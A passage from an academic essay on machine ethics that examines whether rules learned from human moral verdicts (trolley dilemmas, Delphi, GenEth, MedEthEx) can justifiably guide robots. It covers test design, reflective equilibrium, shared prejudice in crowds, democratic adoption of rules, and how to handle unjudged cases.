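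This weakens Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's argument for automating double effect, which assumes that people will expect machines to resolve dilemmas in human-like ways. They themselves cite Malle and colleagues' experiment as evidence that rigorous models of the doctrine are needed. But if people hold robots to a different standard, a program that perfectly reproduces verdicts on human agents will mispredict verdicts on robots.

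Personal force is especially hard to apply to robots, because Greene and colleagues' definition requires the force to come from the agent's muscles. A robot's arm and a trapdoor may both run on electric motors. People might judge a robot's shove as they would a person's, or as they would a trapdoor's opening, and only verdicts about robots can show which. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, argue that researchers also need to study how a robot's touch and physical presence affect people over longer periods, which a single verdict on a written case can't measure.

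A learned rule can also depend on which question people were asked. Malle and colleagues asked separately about permissibility, wrongness and blame. Someone may think a robot is permitted to do nothing and still blame it for letting five people die, so a rule learned from blame could require an act that a rule learned from permissibility leaves optional.

### A test procedure

These experiments suggest a way to test a learned rule:

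1. List the rival rules and what each predicts. If they depend on whether the harm is a means, whether the agent uses personal force and whether the agent creates a new threat, there are eight combinations of features. Testing both human and robot agents makes sixteen. The cases should cover every combination on which the rules disagree.
2. Classify the cases before collecting verdicts. In one of Greene and colleagues' cases, the agent pushes a man off a bridge because he blocks the way to the switch. They count this as harm used as a means, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program would call it a side effect, because the agent would get through if the man vanished.
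3. Write several stories for each combination, so that an oddity in one story doesn't look like the effect of a rule. Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014), in *Moral judgment reloaded*, offer 46 dilemmas that they revised to control length, style and question format as well as personal force and intention.
4. Reword the cases and change their order. One kind of rewording is to describe the same outcome as lives saved or as lives lost, and McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, have pooled the research on it. Order matters because people try to be consistent. Only 5.8% of Hauser and colleagues' respondents judged Ned and Oscar differently in one session. When the researchers contacted people about 20 weeks after they had judged one of the cases, 33% gave the verdicts that double effect predicts. They had contacted only people whose earlier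 answer fitted that pattern, however, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.
5. Ask people what they think would really happen. In Greene and colleagues' experiments, people who expected the plan to turn out worse than the story said also found it less acceptable. They may have been judging a different case from the one the program received.
6. Hold out whole types of case. A program that learns from trolleys should face speedboats or hospitals, and some combinations of features should appear only in the test. A random split would put the same kinds of case on both sides, as in the worked example.
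7. Recruit enough people for the smallest difference that matters. Hauser and colleagues calculated that 22 people would give a 95% chance of detecting the difference between the switch and footbridge cases, but that the Loop pair would take 391.
8. Compare the score with the ceiling set by disagreement among people, as Agrawal and colleagues did with the majority choice in each dilemma.

For Hauser and colleagues' four cases, the ceiling in step 8 is 76.5%, the average size of the majority. The ban on pushing reaches it and double effect comes within three points. But both rules get the Loop pair wrong, so the tester should report each type of case separately. GenEth's 88% was also the ceiling for its test, because its answers matched those of the majority of ethicists on every question.

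The ceiling applies to rules that give everyone the same verdict. A model that learns each person's weights, like Kim and colleagues', can exceed it by predicting who will disagree. A model that predicts the share of people who give each verdict can in principle be exactly right even when people disagree, and the tester can then check whether it reproduces the 16-point gap between Ned and Oscar. Sampling error limits this check. Hauser and colleagues' figure of 56% has a margin of three points either way, so their data can't distinguish a model that predicts 55% from one that predicts 58%.

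## Whether a rule that reproduces verdicts may guide a machine

An induced rule might predict people's verdicts on trolley cases with pushes, trapdoors and loops in several countries, and also how many people will dissent. Such a rule would describe those people's moral judgments very well, but an engineer who wants to install it in a hospital robot would still need a reason why the robot should follow it.

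In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim treat the programmer as the moral agent and ask which rules a person may ethically put into a machine. Some researchers would trust a rule because ethicists agree with it, others because ordinary people do. Philosophers often prefer Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their verdicts and principles in light of each other. A rule might also bind a public machine because the people affected chose the rule fairly, whether or not it is the true morality.

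### The agreement of ethicists

Anderson and Anderson hold that autonomous systems should follow explicit principles on which ethicists have reached a consensus. They argue, in a passage that Hooker and Kim quote, that thinking long and deeply about ethics produces expertise, and that ordinary people are unlikely to be the best judges of a dilemma. Ross had similarly claimed that ethics has to start from what thoughtful people with a good education believe, much as natural science starts from what people observe with their senses.

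Hooker and Kim reply that an intuition is not an argument, whoever has it. They also say that irrelevant details of a situation sway people's intuitions and that professional ethicists do no better than anyone else. The second complaint is weaker because, as they admit in a footnote, the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour. An ethicist who eats meat despite condemning it may be weak-willed, but her judgment about meat could still be sound.

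They also think it odd to rely on human intuition when a main reason for building self-driving cars is that human drivers make mistakes. The comparison is loose, because a car can avoid the mistakes of a tired or drunk driver and still rely on people's judgment that a pedestrian's safety matters more than damage to the car.

Hooker and Kim's point about disagreement is better. The Andersons would keep machines out of genuine disputes among ethicists, but not choosing is itself a choice. If a patient refuses a pill, a care robot either reports it or keeps quiet, even when ethicists disagree about which is right.

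Another objection, from Hooker and Kim, applies only to systems that add up scores, which the MedEthEx rule does not do. They imagine a company that sends an innocent manager to prison to boost its share price. If ten thousand others each gain one point, they argue, the Andersons' system must score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to prevent this, although −2 would be enough if only one person gained. But one clause of the rule prefers any option that is at least 3 points better for autonomy, however large the benefits of the alternative. Autonomy scores of −2 and +2 for the two options would therefore protect the manager no matter how many shareholders gained.

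### Testing reasons for consistency

Hooker and Kim want to replace intuitions with tests of an agent's reasons. They write an action plan as a conditional, C ⇒ A, where C lists the reasons and A is the act. An ethical plan has to pass three tests:

- Generalization: the agent can rationally believe that the reasons would still hold if everyone who had them acted the same way.
- Joint autonomy: the plan does not interfere with other people's coherent plans, for instance by coercing, injuring or killing them.
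- Utility: no available alternative that passes the generalization and autonomy tests would produce more utility.

In symbols, agent a's plan is generalizable only if

`◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)) )`

where P means "it is physically possible that" and ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe that".

In one of Hooker and Kim's examples, an ambulance driver uses the siren because he is late for an appointment and can get away with it. If every driver did this whenever being on time was important, the city would crack down and he could no longer get away with it, so his plan fails the test. A narrower plan, only for drivers who are late to meet their boss in heavy traffic, would pass because that situation is so rare. To rule this out, Hooker and Kim require the most general description that is true to the agent's reasoning, which a person still has to find. If the driver would also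 use the siren to collect his children, then the boss is not part of his real reason.

Hooker and Kim apply the tests to a case from the Andersons' work. A patient refuses a pill that would make him a little more comfortable, and a machine can either notify the supervisor or not. Following Buchanan and Brock, the Andersons take "don't notify" as the correct answer and score notifying as a violation of autonomy. Hooker and Kim looked for a justification in Buchanan and Brock's book and found only expert opinion. By Hooker and Kim's own definition, notifying does not violate autonomy, because even if the patient prefers that the supervisor not know, a preference is not an action plan. They also assume that notifying does more good, so their utility test requires it, which reverses the verdict the Andersons gave their program. If the supervisor would respond by withdrawing privileges that the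 patient planned to use, the machine would need the patient's informed consent beforehand.

This is not obviously an improvement. By the same definition, a robot that read a patient's diagnosis aloud in the canteen would not violate his autonomy unless the announcement interfered with one of his plans. The utility test might forbid the announcement, but many people would say that announcing the diagnosis wrongs him whatever the utilities are. Anyone who rejects the definition for that reason is using a verdict on a case to correct a principle, the kind of reasoning Hooker and Kim wanted to avoid.

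The trolley cases raise the same problem, although Hooker and Kim don't discuss them. The bystander knows that the diverted trolley will kill the worker on the side track and so end all the worker's plans. The autonomy test therefore seems to forbid throwing the switch as well as pushing the man. Hooker and Kim could accept this result, as Thomson did for the bystander in 2008, or they could refine the concept of interference, which they leave unanalysed. Choosing between these options requires a moral judgment, although they say their method calls on human judgment only in matters of fact.

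In *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight gives a general reason to expect such difficulties. He thinks nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, which leaves little choice but to appeal to some kind of human judgment. If he is right, Hooker and Kim's objections are a good reason for designers to be selective about intuitions, but designers can't avoid intuitions altogether.

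### The agreement of ordinary people

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord appeal to a much wider group. They write that double effect "in a sense rises above philosophical debates about which ethical theory is preferred". As evidence, they cite its role in the law and in the judgments of ordinary people of every ethical persuasion. If utilitarians, Kantians and people with no theory gave the same verdicts, an engineer could program those verdicts without choosing a theory.

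But a convinced utilitarian thinks that the bystander should push the man, and learning that 89% of people disagree gives her little reason to change her mind. She already attributes that figure to most people's recoil from shoving someone to his death. The doctrine's popularity is better evidence that the public would tolerate a machine that followed it. Even that is uncertain, because people seem to hold robots to a different standard.

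Delphi gave this dispute a concrete example, since anyone could ask it questions. Its makers describe it as a model of descriptive ethics, which studies what people believe. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object that a moral judgment is by nature a prescription. Delphi answers "it's bad", whereas a description would be "People think abandoning babies is bad". On their view, a program that produces such answers creates and reinforces norms, whatever its makers intend.

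In a later version of their preprint, Jiang and colleagues replied by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, which since 1981 has asked thousands of people for their moral views and reported the most common answers by country or region. The social scientists who run the survey do not endorse those answers by reporting them, and Jiang and colleagues say that people can interpret Delphi's answers in the same way. The claim that everyone should follow the dominant opinion needs further arguments, which Jiang and colleagues do not offer.

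This reply works better for a table of percentages than for Delphi. A survey shows how many people hold each view and where they live, but Delphi's users see only a verdict such as "it's rude". The website did carry the notice "Model outputs should not be used for advice for humans", which may help a careful reader.

A notice can't help when another program uses the output. In an example from the Delphi preprint, a language model writes a story one sentence at a time. At each step it generates five continuations, Delphi scores them for moral acceptability, and the program keeps the one with the best score or picks among several very high ones. Annotators rated the resulting stories 12.1% to 30.5% higher on measures such as care and fairness than stories from the best competing method. Pleasanter stories do no harm, but a prediction of the crowd's opinion is still guiding the program's choice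 of each sentence.

Talat and colleagues also doubt that all of Delphi's verdicts are moral. Delphi's verdicts include that it is bad to drink soy milk if one is allergic to soy, which is a matter of health, and that Mormons shouldn't drink coffee, which is a religious rule. In their 2025 journal article, Jiang and colleagues defend this mixture by citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent distinction between moral norms and social conventions. Even so, the norms may differ in who is entitled to enforce them. A kitchen robot could reasonably warn someone about an allergy, but if it refused to serve coffee to a Mormon who asked for it, it would be enforcing a rule that he is entitled to decide whether to follow.

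The journal article also cites research in law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy that finds important similarities between people's moral systems. Its authors hope that machines might learn what nearly everyone agrees on. That would remove much of the dispute about whose verdicts to use, but a view that nearly everyone shares can still be wrong.

### Independent and shared mistakes

Large groups are sometimes much more accurate than their members. Talat and colleagues recall a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess came very close to the true weight. Jiang and colleagues give the example of guessing the number of marbles in a jar, and suggest that a believer in objective moral truths could argue that averaging many moral judgments approaches the truth in the same way, though they take no position themselves.

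Suppose 101 judges each get 30% of cases wrong and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least 51 judges err in the same case. On average about 30 do, and the probability of 51 or more is about 0.000013, or one case in 77,000. A rule that copied the majority would be far more reliable than any single judge.

Now suppose that a prejudice misleads all the judges in 10% of cases. In the other 90% they err independently, about 22% of the time, so each judge is still wrong in 30% of all cases. The majority is now wrong in 10% of cases, and adding another thousand judges with the same prejudice would not lower that rate. If the judges share all their mistakes, the majority is no better than a single judge.

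| | All mistakes independent | Prejudice in 10% of cases | All mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each judge is wrong in | 30% of cases | 30% of cases | 30% of cases |
| The majority is wrong in | 0.001% of cases | 10% of cases | 30% of cases |
| All 101 judges agree in | Almost no cases | 10% of cases, nearly all wrong | Every case |

A rule that copies the majority gets a perfect score in all three situations if researchers test it against the majority's verdicts. The middle column also shows that if a developer kept only unanimous verdicts, reasonably assuming these were the safest, they would keep the prejudiced verdicts and discard nearly everything else. This happens because independent mistakes make 101 judges disagree in almost every ordinary case.

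Talat and colleagues give the example of hostility to Roma people, which most people share in some parts of Europe. A larger survey there would only measure the prejudice more precisely. Ethicists can share mistakes too, especially if they trained in the same few departments and read the same books. Their consensus is more convincing when they start from rival theories, because they are then less likely to make the same mistakes.

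Someone can eventually empty the jar and count the marbles, which would reveal if thick glass had made everyone guess too high. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality like the weight of an ox, because no single answer exists that anyone could verify. A believer in objective moral truth can reply that a right answer may exist even if nobody can measure it, but still can't tell from the votes alone which column of the table describes the judges.

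In their human rights test, Delphi's makers used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as the standard rather than crowd verdicts, and counted every departure from it as evidence of bias. They acknowledge that this standard excludes some opinions, such as those of people who support slavery. The choice is easy to defend, but not on the grounds that the crowd agrees with it, since the purpose of the test was to find where a model of the crowd goes wrong.

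### What reflective equilibrium requires

Rawls published an early version of the method in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). The 2025 article on Delphi says this procedure foreshadowed the system's design, but Rawls was much more selective about which verdicts to count.

He begins by choosing the judges. They need only normal intelligence and ordinary knowledge of the world, but they must know the facts of the case, look for reasons on each side, allow for their own biases and imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. He doesn't choose them by their opinions, because he wants to use those opinions as evidence for principles. Only some of their judgments count:

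- The judge has nothing to fear or gain from the decision.
- The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one that is not especially difficult.
- The judge has looked carefully into the facts and given everyone concerned a chance to speak.
- The judge feels certain.
- Other competent judges decide similar cases in the same way, and continue to do so over time.
- The judge does not reach the decision by consciously applying an ethical principle.

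The ban on applying principles prevents circular reasoning. If someone forbids the push because she accepts double effect, her verdict is not evidence for double effect.

Rawls then looks for what he calls an explication, a set of principles that a competent person could apply to the same cases to reach the same judgments, one by one. The principles must be expressible in ordinary language. He presumes that they will at least approximate reasonable principles, but he calls the search a heuristic device and says there are no mechanical methods of discovery.

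Hardly any of the verdicts used in machine ethics would meet these conditions. Rawls excludes all judgments on hypothetical cases, which rules out the trolley surveys and the Moral Machine. Delphi's crowdworkers judged short descriptions and could not look into the facts or hear from anyone involved. Verdicts on Ned's switch are divided, so they would fail the requirement of agreement even if the case were real. GenEth consults ethicists, but it asks them to name the morally relevant features of each case, which encourages them to apply principles consciously.

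Delphi would not count as an explication either, because nobody can state its parameters in ordinary language. GenEth's clauses come much closer.

The 1951 conditions have drawbacks of their own for machines. Designers have to decide what a new kind of robot will do before it encounters any real cases, so they can't ignore hypothetical ones. And a prejudice that every competent judge shared would satisfy the requirement that judges agree.

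Rawls's later version of reflective equilibrium deals with shared prejudice by allowing theory to overturn verdicts. Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that people's judgments may reflect accidents of history and personality, so the judgments alone may not justify the views they express. It describes the method as adjusting principles and judgments to each other in the light of relevant argument and theory. In the wide form, a person also considers rival principles and the philosophical arguments for them. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium*, she doesn't have to favour any type of belief when her beliefs conflict. She may revise her judgment of a case, her moral theory or a background belief, depending on what seems most likely to be true after thorough reflection.

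If someone's verdicts on the switch and the footbridge fit the means condition, that condition is only a candidate until she has weighed it against other cases, principles and arguments. She may read Foot's hospital case and find that she would forbid making the gas, although the death would be a side effect. She would also need to consider Foot's rival principle about injuring and aiding, and the arguments over whether intentions affect permissibility. She might then add a condition to double effect, replace it with Foot's principle, or decide that her verdict on the footbridge was mere squeamishness.

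The learning systems leave out much of this process.

| | GenEth | Moral Machine models | Delphi | Delphi-Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Ethicists | Visitors to a website | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers |
| Can people read the principles? | Yes | Only as weights | No | Yes, for the added rules |
| Can a principle overturn a verdict? | Only if the ethicist agrees | No | No | Yes, automatically |
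| Does the system weigh arguments for rival theories? | No | No | No | No |

XHAIL and MedEthEx treat verdicts as fixed. GenEth's check for contradictions may lead an ethicist to revise a verdict, but it won't raise an objection from moral theory. Delphi-Hybrid comes closest to Rawls's later method because it can discard verdicts, but it settles conflicts by number and weight, whereas a philosopher would ask which side had the better reasons. If nine prejudiced judgments conflicted with one sound principle, the principle would lose unless someone had given it enough weight beforehand.

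Talat and colleagues doubt that diverse verdicts can produce guidance at all. They argue that because people's moral judgments conflict, praising diversity in the data for a model that gives guidance amounts to wanting the model to contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues reply that only the final principles need to be consistent. Scientists also start with conflicting reports and correct them with better sampling or better theory.

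This reply is convincing as an account of moral philosophy, but it doesn't help Delphi much. Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi doesn't resolve inconsistencies as these philosophical methods require. It labels practising the drums okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It labels torturing a cat "in secret" cruel, but doing it "if others don't see it" okay. In the journal article, Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi does not complete both ends of reflective equilibrium, and they present it as a foundation for work that might.

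Reflective equilibrium is also slow, and two careful people may finish with different principles. An engineer with a deadline can't wait for them to agree. At most, the method can give her a rule that has survived the objections raised so far, so she should build the machine so that people can change the rule when someone raises a better objection.

### Rules that people adopt

Nobody thinks driving on the left is morally better than driving on the right. But once a country has chosen the left, a driver who prefers the right has a strong reason to conform, because everyone else relies on the rule.

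A rule for public machines might bind in a similar way. People who will never agree about the footbridge still share pavements and hospital wards with robots, and they need to know what the robots will do. If they choose a rule by a procedure that gives everyone affected a say and lets them press for changes later, a robot's owner has reason to respect the rule even if she voted against it. If she substituted her own moral theory, she would be imposing it on everyone who met the robot. On this view, the rule doesn't have to be the true morality or match most people's verdicts exactly.

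Learning from verdicts might seem to suit this purpose. The 2025 article on Delphi argues that learning from many people's examples reduces the influence of the researchers' own values. Noothigattu and colleagues built their system to turn preferences into collective decisions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's point about the law is also stronger here than in an argument about which theory is correct, because laws can bind people who disagree with them.

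Talat and colleagues deny that gathering verdicts makes a rule democratic. They call deriving guidance from existing judgments "populism without democracy" because it appeals to majorities without giving anyone a chance to take part or to argue. The Moral Machine's players did not debate beforehand and could not repeal the result. Delphi's crowdworkers have no control over the new verdicts the model produces from their old ones.

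It is also unclear who should answer for those verdicts, since they are not the opinion of any person, company or organization. European data protection law gives people a right to challenge some automated decisions, but Talat and colleagues point out that exercising that right would be difficult if the moral prediction were hidden inside a larger system.

This is a strong objection to training a model on people's opinions and then simply installing it, but it still allows an induced rule to serve as a first draft. A hospital could publish the MedEthEx rule in plain words, invite patients and nurses to dispute it, then amend it and have a committee adopt it for a year. The rule's authority would then come from its adoption, not from its fit with the original four verdicts. Delphi would be a poor candidate for this process because nobody can debate its parameters line by line and its answers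 can change within 15 minutes.

Public adoption would also limit what engineers could do. If a parliament adopted double effect in Mangan's words and an engineer then installed HERA's formula, the machine would apply a much weaker test of proportionality, which the parliament had not approved. The encoding would therefore need public approval as well.

A fair procedure can still produce an unjust rule. For example, most people in a town could vote to have a security robot follow Roma customers around the shops. The vote gives the robot's owner some reason to comply, but not nearly enough. Democracies often protect some rights from ordinary majorities for this reason, and deciding which rights to protect takes the kind of moral argument that voting was supposed to make unnecessary. Legitimacy can therefore help people choose a rule only when the options are already morally tolerable.

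Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) would rather keep machines out of moral judgment altogether. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, the published version of their critique, calls models that make such judgments "unsafe at any accuracy". They compare good safety engineering to a seat belt, which protects passengers without any understanding of ethics. That is good advice wherever a simple safeguard is enough. But a robot that hands out medicine, unlike a seat belt, has to put either a patient's comfort or his wish for privacy first, and its designers decide which, even if they install no moral rule.

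### Cases that nobody has judged

A machine will also meet cases unlike any that people have judged. For example, a care robot that learned its rule from trolley verdicts might be about to give a resident a painkiller when another resident stops breathing. The robot's alarm is broken, but if it withholds the painkiller, the first resident's cries will bring the nurse in time to help the other.

"Never kill as a means", "never harm as a means" and "never push anyone" all fit the standard trolley verdicts, but only the second forbids the robot from withholding the dose. Agreement about trolleys among ethicists or the public therefore doesn't imply agreement about this case. A committee that adopted the rule after discussing deadly accidents might not have considered pain.

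In his 1951 paper, Rawls requires that we state precisely which judgments a set of principles is meant to explicate. For a rule learned from human verdicts, an engineer could likewise list the kinds of cases those verdicts covered and have the robot call a person in any other kind.

Knowing why a rule holds can justify extending it to new cases. Quinn defended something like the means condition on the ground that people are not available for others to use. This reason covers the resident's pain as well as a death, though saving a life might still outweigh a few minutes of pain. Someone else might defend the condition only because plans to kill one person for the sake of others so often go wrong. That reason hardly applies to a short delay in giving a painkiller. An engineer who knows only that the rule matched earlier verdicts has no basis for deciding whether to extend it to the resident's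 pain.

A model without a known rationale can still predict verdicts well in unfamiliar cases. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations of varying complexity to test whether Delphi generalizes beyond its training data. When they added context to a simple situation, Delphi's verdict always shifted in the same direction as people's, and it matched the size of the shift in 74.5% of cases.

Medicine has a precedent for relying on something without knowing why it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, but they could check whether a patient's headache had gone. The corresponding check on Delphi is to ask people for more verdicts, which shows whether Delphi still predicts their verdicts but not whether those verdicts are right.

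Hooker and Kim's approach has an advantage here, despite its problems with intuition. If a machine stores the reasons behind each rule, it can cite them when it acts, and a person can check whether they still apply. A rule that allows notification because patients consented to it on admission does not justify notifying anyone about a visitor who has not consented. A model trained only on verdicts would still return an answer about the visitor, and nothing would distinguish that answer from its others.

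Calling a person is a sensible default when a case falls outside a rule's tested range. The care robot with the broken alarm can't call anyone without withholding the painkiller, so its designers would have to decide beforehand what it should do when nobody is available.
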